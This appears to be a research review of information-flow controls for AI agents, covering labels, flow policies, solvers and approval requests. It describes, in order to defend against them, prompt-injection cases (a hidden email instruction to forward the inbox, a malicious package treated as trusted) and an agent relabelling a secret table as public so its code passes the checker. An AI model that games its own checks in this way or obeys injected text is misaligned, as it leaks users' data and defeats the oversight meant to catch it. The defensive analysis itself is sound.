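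FlowSh needs few settings, but one of them can have large effects. Kim and colleagues labelled data from most network addresses as untrusted but data from package repositories, which supply software libraries, as trusted. Without this exception, installing an ordinary library would make everything that follows untrusted. But anyone can publish to some popular repositories. If an agent installed a malicious package while its context was otherwise trusted, the package would presumably count as trusted too, and the policy would let it send private files anywhere. A reviewer might approve the line "package repositories: trusted, public" without realising this.

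The researchers also labelled the files for each task themselves. When the agent had to fix a software issue, for example, they marked the project folder as trusted and readable by the engineering team. An ordinary user would have to supply that information or accept the default, which treats unlabelled files as untrusted and private to the user.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that "complex rule sets can be difficult to configure correctly". They argue that FlowSh reduces the effort and the risk of mistakes because people configure only labels and flow policies, whereas two similar systems have languages for writing many kinds of security policy. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by asking anyone else to configure FlowSh.

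### Who handles the exceptions

Users of TACIT and ELBA get no approval requests partly because neither paper includes a step for granting exceptions. In TACIT's design, someone with permission can unwrap classified data, but the agent can't. If the agent summarises secret contracts and a lawyer at another firm needs the summary, a person has to decide whether to release it, and the tests didn't include that decision.

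ELBA's results give some idea of how much useful work may need exceptions. Zhou and colleagues tested it with four models on AgentDojo's 21 messaging tasks. It completed 14 to 18 tasks without policies and 8 to 10 with them. CaMeL completed 4 to 6 with its own policies on, probably because it has to write its program before seeing any data, while an ELBA agent can read a message and then decide what to do.

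In a harsher test, Zhou and colleagues made ELBA's subagents obey any malicious instruction they read. The policies stopped all 735 attacks with every model, while up to 42% succeeded without them. But ELBA also completed fewer tasks with the policies, between 40% and 48% instead of between 67% and 76%. Zhou and colleagues suggest using such strict rules as a filter, so that safe actions proceed and a person approves the rest. Microsoft's prototypes and FlowSh already work this way, and the earlier approval counts show how much this can help.

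### Whether users can supply the labels

In most of these designs, developers or administrators write the rules. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plug-ins as of April 2026 to examine how people take part in securing AI agents. Eight papers proposed labels for data, tools or agents, but none of the production systems let users work with such labels. At least 14 of these systems used written policies, and similar numbers used approval requests and limits on what the agent could reach.

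Wang and colleagues compare the labelling schemes by who supplies the labels and how many are needed. They classify FIDES as requiring security experts to label every input before the system runs. CaMeL needs fewer labels because it can refuse anything unlabelled, but they say its labels come from end users, and they call it "a strong assumption" that users can say which tools or agents to trust. Siddiqui and colleagues' method, which drops the labels of unused documents, needs labels only for inputs and sinks, and the software works out the rest.

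Their doubt about end users seems justified. A receptionist at the clinic may know that a supplier is honest but have no way to tell whether its ordering tool also sends search terms to another company. Wang and colleagues think the deeper problem is that labels and lattices don't match how people think about their data. They point out that even the schemes requiring the least effort have no production users.

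That argument has two weaknesses. The schemes date from 2024 or later, so companies may not have had time to adopt them. The survey also counts only labels that users can see and control, so it leaves out Salesforce's internal data labels. In Microsoft's prototype for Copilot CLI, GitHub's tool server supplies the labels, and the user sees a message only when an action breaks a policy. Users have to turn the feature on and it covers only some of GitHub's tools, so this isn't normal production use, but it shows that a product can use labels without asking users to write them. The survey is therefore better evidence against making users label data than against labelling itself.

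Wang and colleagues found that when end users write rules for production agents, they mostly write instructions in ordinary language and rely on the model to follow them, though a malicious document might cause the model to ignore them. Developers and administrators write most of the policies that are enforced by software outside the model. End users may therefore have less reliable control over an agent than developers and administrators do, even though they know the task best.

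### Code that runs once and code that stays

The tests of these designs cover what an agent does while it works. They don't show that people can skip reviewing software the agent leaves behind for others to run and maintain.

One of TACIT's own tests illustrates the difference. Odersky and colleagues had MiniMax repair software using SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from GitHub. It solved 41.7% of them through TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools. The compiler checked the Scala programs that the agent used to search and edit the files, but it treated the repair itself as text to put in a file. In a simplified example, an agent could write:

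```
access("login.py").write("log(password)")
```

The compiler would accept this line if the agent had permission to edit `login.py`. When someone later ran the edited program outside TACIT, it would write users' passwords to a log, and TACIT could not stop it. A person, or a flow checker for the program's own language, would have to find the leak.

FlowSh's policy also lets an agent edit most files in the project folder after reading untrusted data. It protects files that other software runs automatically, such as Git hooks, but not ordinary source code. A stranger's message could therefore lead the agent to add a security flaw without triggering an approval request. FlowSh would label the changed file untrusted and take that label into account in later commands. But it stores the label in file metadata that Git doesn't record, so a colleague who downloaded the change through Git would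 get the code without the label.

Microsoft's design similarly lets an agent finish its task without approval if it reads only public issues and works only in a public repository, because it then has no secrets to leak. A stranger who wrote one of those issues could still have influenced the code, so maintainers should review the change as carefully as if the stranger had submitted it.

ELBA comes closest to covering lasting software because its types apply to the surrounding application as well as the agent's programs. Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the language's type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents. If an agent wrote the application too, the compiler could check it the same way. A reviewer could then read the types and the trusted library to find out whether the application obeyed its flow rules. In the tests, however, the researchers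 supplied the application and the agents wrote only the programs inside it.

The tests suggest that AI can cope with languages that human programmers have found laborious. In TACIT's customer-service tests, between 0.3% and 7.9% of the agents' programs needed another attempt after a compiler error, depending on the model and the domain. ELBA's agents needed an average of 0.13 retries per run. By comparison, the graduate student who added labels to the poker program spent 150 hours on it. But the agents wrote short programs against interfaces that people had already prepared. The tests don't show how well agents would do in a large application, where they would also have to keep labels consistent across thousands of functions and decide where to declassify data.

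## Can AI write or check the labels and policies?

An agent that writes a large application could also write its labels, which would save people most of the labelling work. It could also make the check worthless. Suppose an online shop asks an agent to add a page of recent orders to its website, and the agent writes this:

```
1  customers = read_table("customers")     // source: secret
2  page      = format_orders(customers)
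3  publish(page)                           // sink: accepts public
```

The checker rejects line 3 because the page contains customers' names and addresses. The agent can remove these details from the page, or it can relabel the table by changing "secret" to "public" in line 1. Either edit makes the program compile, but relabelling changes only one word and lets the shop publish its customers' details. If the agent's only goal is a program that compiles, it has no reason to prefer the safe edit.

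Such a check is circular when the code's author also chooses all the labels, because it shows only that the author was consistent. For every flow from a source s to a sink k, the checker confirms that λ(s) ⊑ λ(k), where λ gives the declared labels. The author can give every source and sink the same label ℓ. Since ℓ ⊑ ℓ is always true, any program then passes, even one that steals data.

A consistency check has some value when the author is honest. If an agent labels the table secret and forgets this 5,000 lines later, the checker will catch the slip. It won't catch a mistake that the agent makes everywhere, such as believing that the table holds only product names. Barring the agent from setting the source and sink labels isn't quite enough, because the agent could get the same result with a false library signature or a new declassification.

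A mathematical proof that a policy satisfies its constraints doesn't necessarily show that the policy does what people intended. *VeriGuard* (2025) describes a system that turns one request in ordinary language into both a policy and the constraints that the policy must provably satisfy. Suppose the clinic asks it to keep contractors away from laboratory results, and the model takes "contractors" to mean people the clinic pays directly. The policy and the constraints would then both allow Victor, who works for the manufacturer of the blood analyser, to see the results, and the proof would succeed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly criticises systems that rely on an unvalidated model call to translate people's wishes into formal rules.

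### Signatures that software can check

Library signatures are the easiest labels to hand over to AI, because the library's code determines whether a signature is right. Kishor, Nicolet and Dodds (2026), in *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models*, had a language model write signatures for functions in the programming language Go, and then tested them with a checker that uses no AI. In simplified form, one of their examples is:

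```
process(log, request):
    body = parse(request)
    if body is empty then return "failed to parse"
    write request.host and body to log
    return nothing
```

The model's signature declares one flow, from `request` to `log`. The checker tests it in four steps:

1. It lists every flow that could exist between the function's inputs and outputs. The function could change `log` or `request`, so both count as outputs along with the returned error.
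2. It removes the declared flow. Three others remain, and the signature is right only if none of them can happen: `log` to `request`, `log` to the error, and `request` to the error.
3. It finds that the error is always a fixed message or nothing, which rules out both flows to the error.
4. It works out what the functions that `process` calls must not do, and proves that the logging function never changes `request`. This rules out the last flow.

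The model wrote 97 signatures for six Go projects. Some covered many versions of the same function, so the checker had 2,535 functions to examine. The checker proved the signatures right for 93% of them. For another 2%, it found no error, but the code used language features that it can't fully analyse. It couldn't complete the proof for the remaining 118 functions (5%). All 118 were in the largest project, where the model had left some signatures uncorrected even though it could run the checker.

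The 93% is less impressive than it sounds because, for more than 2,000 functions, the model's answer was that every input might flow to every output, which is safe for any ordinary function. Such broad answers could have caused many false alarms, but Kishor and colleagues found no additional ones. The check took less than three minutes on every project. Speed matters because the proofs apply to one version of an application, so developers have to repeat the check whenever the code changes.

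The checker also ignores implicit flows. In the example, the message "failed to parse" reveals that the request had no content, yet the checker accepts a signature with no flow from `request` to the error. The checker can therefore help find many bugs but can't establish noninterference. *Symmaries* (2025) presents a tool that derives signatures for Java code without a language model and covers implicit flows.

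### Labels for sources and sinks

Analyzing the code cannot determine whether a table is secret, so researchers compare AI's labels for sources and sinks with labels that people wrote or with known security flaws. Most of this work is on taint analysis, a technique related to information-flow control that searches code for paths from untrusted sources to dangerous sinks.

For *Artemis* (2025), researchers identified 44 sources and 40 sinks in PHP libraries by hand. GPT-4o missed two of the sources because the code comments lacked enough detail about them. *Multi-Agent Taint Specification Extraction for Vulnerability Detection* (Ghebremichael, Vasan and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, with 162 known flaws in JavaScript packages that CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding security flaws, had missed. CodeQL found 106 of them when given sources, sinks and other information from GPT-5 models.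 The new sources and sinks alone were enough for 81 of these. The flaws had been public since 2021 or earlier, so some may have been in the models' training data.

In this study's preliminary test on ten flaws, the system missed one because a model wrongly classified a library function as making untrusted data safe. A mistake like this removes a warning, so a person who reads only the warnings won't discover it. When the researchers searched ten popular packages for unknown flaws, they got 34 alerts, of which 13 were correct and revealed four new flaws. In 11 of the false alerts, the models correctly traced untrusted data to a dangerous sink but failed to recognize that the developers intended it to go there. One package, for example, exists to pass a user's commands to the shell.

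Newer models seem to reduce false alarms more than missed flaws. IRIS is an earlier tool that uses a language model to label sources and sinks in Java programs. When *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reran it with GPT-5.4, the share of correct warnings rose from 6% to 20% for flaws that let attackers run commands. But stronger models didn't substantially increase the share of flaws that such tools found.

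Models also have trouble with code that calls other models. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.5 could tell when an attacker's text would pass through a language model's response to a dangerous sink. GPT-5.5 had an F1 score of 50%. This score reflects both missed flows and false alarms, and 100% would mean no mistakes.

### Drafting whole policies

An AI-written policy can fail in an obvious way or a hidden one. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a language model on 372 access requirements. When simply prompted for a policy, the model got fewer than one in six fully correct. Most of the failures were harmless because the model produced no usable policy, which somebody would notice.

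The simple prompt produced a policy for 77 requirements, and the hidden failures were among these. Eight of the 77 needed rules that deny access, and the model wrote those rules completely for only three. A structured process that built the policy in stages got seven of the eight right. The sample is small, but a missing denial rule makes a policy too loose, so people are unlikely to complain about it.

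Human review can make AI drafts useful. In *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), security engineers reviewed AI-drafted policies for two systems, one in human resources and one in security operations, and deployed them after minimal changes. This saved the engineers time, but they were experts who had also written reference policies to compare with the drafts.

### AI reviews of instruction files

An organisation might have a second AI review the policy instead. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined a related kind of review. It looked at who had reviewed 2,870 proposed changes to instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, which many software projects use to tell coding agents what commands to run and which files to leave alone.

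In 71.9% of cases, neither a human nor an AI gave the instructions a substantive review. For 949 changes, reviewers commented on other parts of the same proposal but not on the instructions. Reviewers could overlook label changes in the same way if agents submit them together with large code changes. The circular arrangement already exists. Of the 2,675 changes for which the researchers knew both the author and the reviewers, 148 were written by AI and had only AI reviewers.

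Yang and colleagues then gave three AI reviewers 446 of the changes, along with the full code of each project. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 valid concerns about these changes. OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, raised 3.9% of those concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenAI's Codex 1.3%. Together they raised 6.9%. None noticed any of the 38 cases where an instruction referred to something that had never existed in the project, and none raised more than five of the 98 concerns about whether a rule should exist at all.

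These percentages don't measure how many problems AI can find, because the AI reviewers got credit only for concerns that a human had also raised. The study also doesn't report how often a second human would have raised the same concerns, and none of the three models is among the newest today. But the missed concerns weren't trivial. Where the outcome was known, the people who wrote the changes acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed.

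Instruction files differ from flow policies because they are ordinary prose that an agent has to interpret, and no checker blocks an action that breaks them. A flow policy has exact labels that software can compare, so an AI reviewer can use tools that don't exist for prose. With both, a reviewer still has to ask whether a rule is needed and whether it matches the project. One human reviewer in the study objected that a permissions file allowed every use of `cat`, a command that displays files, because Claude might read a file of passwords and send it to the model's provider. That is a concern about information flow, and a reviewer has to know what is in the file being read to raise it.

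AI reviewers of instruction files also load the file they are reviewing as instructions to themselves, and in several cases they obeyed its rules. An agent might similarly influence an AI reviewer by writing a misleading comment in a flow policy.

### Listing the flows that a change allows

A solver can examine a policy without relying on an AI model's judgement. It takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Amazon's Zelkova turns AWS access policies into formulas to determine, for example, whether anyone on the internet can read a company's storage. Margrave, a research tool that Kathi Fisler, Shriram Krishnamurthi and colleagues presented in 2005, does change-impact analysis, which compares two versions of an access policy and shows which requests get a different result.

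The same method works for flow labels. Suppose the clinic labels its laboratory results, appointments and stock levels secret, and its opening hours public. Its archive accepts secret data, while its website and a data feed to a supplier accept only public data. The clinic asks an agent to let the supplier see how many test kits are left, and the agent proposes a one-word change to the policy:

```
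supplier_feed accepts: public  ->  secret
```

This can look like a stricter setting, but a sink with a higher label accepts more data. If λ stands for the old labels and λ′ for the new ones, the solver looks for every source s and sink k such that

λ′(s) ⊑ λ′(k), but not λ(s) ⊑ λ(k)

The old policy allowed six of the 12 possible flows, and the new one allows nine. The person reviewing the change would see:

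```
Newly allowed:
    stock_levels  ->  supplier_feed
    lab_results   ->  supplier_feed
    appointments  ->  supplier_feed

No longer allowed:
    none
```

The clinic wanted the supplier to receive only stock levels. The reviewer can see at once from the list that the change would also let the supplier receive patients' results and appointments, and can ask for a narrower change.

| Proposed change | Newly allowed flows |
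|---|---|
| Let the supplier feed accept secret data | Stock levels, laboratory results and appointments to the supplier |
| Label stock levels public | Stock levels to the supplier and to the website |
| Add a "supplier" label between public and secret, and give it to both the stock levels and the supplier feed | Stock levels to the supplier |

The last change takes the most text but has the smallest effect, which a reviewer might not expect from the edited lines alone. With so few sources and sinks, a short program could check every pair. A solver is needed when rules contain conditions on values like email addresses or amounts of money, because nobody can list every possible case.

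In the online shop, the same analysis would list every public destination that could now receive customer data because of the agent's one-word edit. A new table has no earlier label to compare, but the tool could treat it as previously secret and list everything its first label allows. Such a list can't reveal that a label is wrong. For example, the clinic's list would look the same if the stock table contained patients' names. An agent could also leave every label unchanged and add a declassification to the code, so a reviewer also needs a list of new declassifications.

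### Dividing the work

In the simplest arrangement, AI proposes labels and policies and a person approves them, as with the environments in TACIT. The remaining risk is that the person approves a bad proposal without recognising it, and the tests with AWS policies showed how easily people misread even short rules. Translating the rules into ordinary language may help, but it can introduce new mistakes. In *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026), Google's Gemini restated sets of formal rules and Claude checked the results. Accuracy was at least 96% for sets of 8 to 22 rules, but in a set of only three, Gemini wrongly merged two that overlapped. Someone who approved that text would have approved a policy different from the one in force.

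One model could also write the code while a different one writes the labels. Data would then leak only if the code sent it to the wrong place and the labels allowed it. If each model made such a mistake in 5% of cases, and the mistakes were independent, both would happen in 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05). But if both models misunderstood the same table for the same reason, the figure could be as high as 5%. Shared misunderstandings are therefore the main remaining source of error. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that adding models doesn't solve this, since in 347 of the 446 changes, none of the three AI reviewers raised any of the concerns that human reviewers did. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends testing policies with scenarios from independent authors, and finds models more convincing as part of a structured process than as the only authority.

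AI can also have permission to tighten rules but not to loosen them. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, apply this to rules about which tools an agent may use. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a solver checks whether

A(new policy) ⊆ A(old policy)

If so, the update takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

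1. The first policy lets the agent search only for that email.
2. The email asks the agent to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes letting the agent read emails, look up Slack accounts and send Slack messages. This expands the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent learns which Slack account should receive the summary, and the model restricts messages to that account. This narrows the policy and takes effect at once.
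4. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If this fools the model into proposing permission to send email, the solver identifies an expansion and the approver can refuse it.

Only 6% of the updates in one benchmark needed approval, and Progent reduced successful attacks there from 39.9% to 1.0%. However, the researchers approved every expansion automatically in that test, to represent a careless user. The low attack rate therefore shows that GPT-4o usually wrote sensible rules, but the test didn't measure whether people would refuse bad ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned that malicious text could lead Progent's model to relax the rules. The solver prevents the model from doing this without approval, but an approver can still agree to it.

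*ActGov* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which a solver must prove that each AI-written policy preserves security requirements fixed in advance. It works like Android's `neverallow` rules, and it can't protect anything that people forgot to include in the requirements.

Similar limits can apply to labels. In *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a model attaches labels from a fixed list to requests that pass between agents. It can't remove a label or invent a reason for releasing data, but it can still fail to attach a label. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) reduces that risk by taking labels from records of who owns the data, though a model still judges whether a proposed message reveals protected information.

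A rule against loosening also doesn't fix a policy that was too loose from the start. If the shop's first policy labelled the customer table public, an agent could keep publishing addresses without asking for an expansion. And if the model tightens a rule too much, legitimate work will stop until someone approves an expansion, which brings back the approval requests the arrangement was supposed to reduce.
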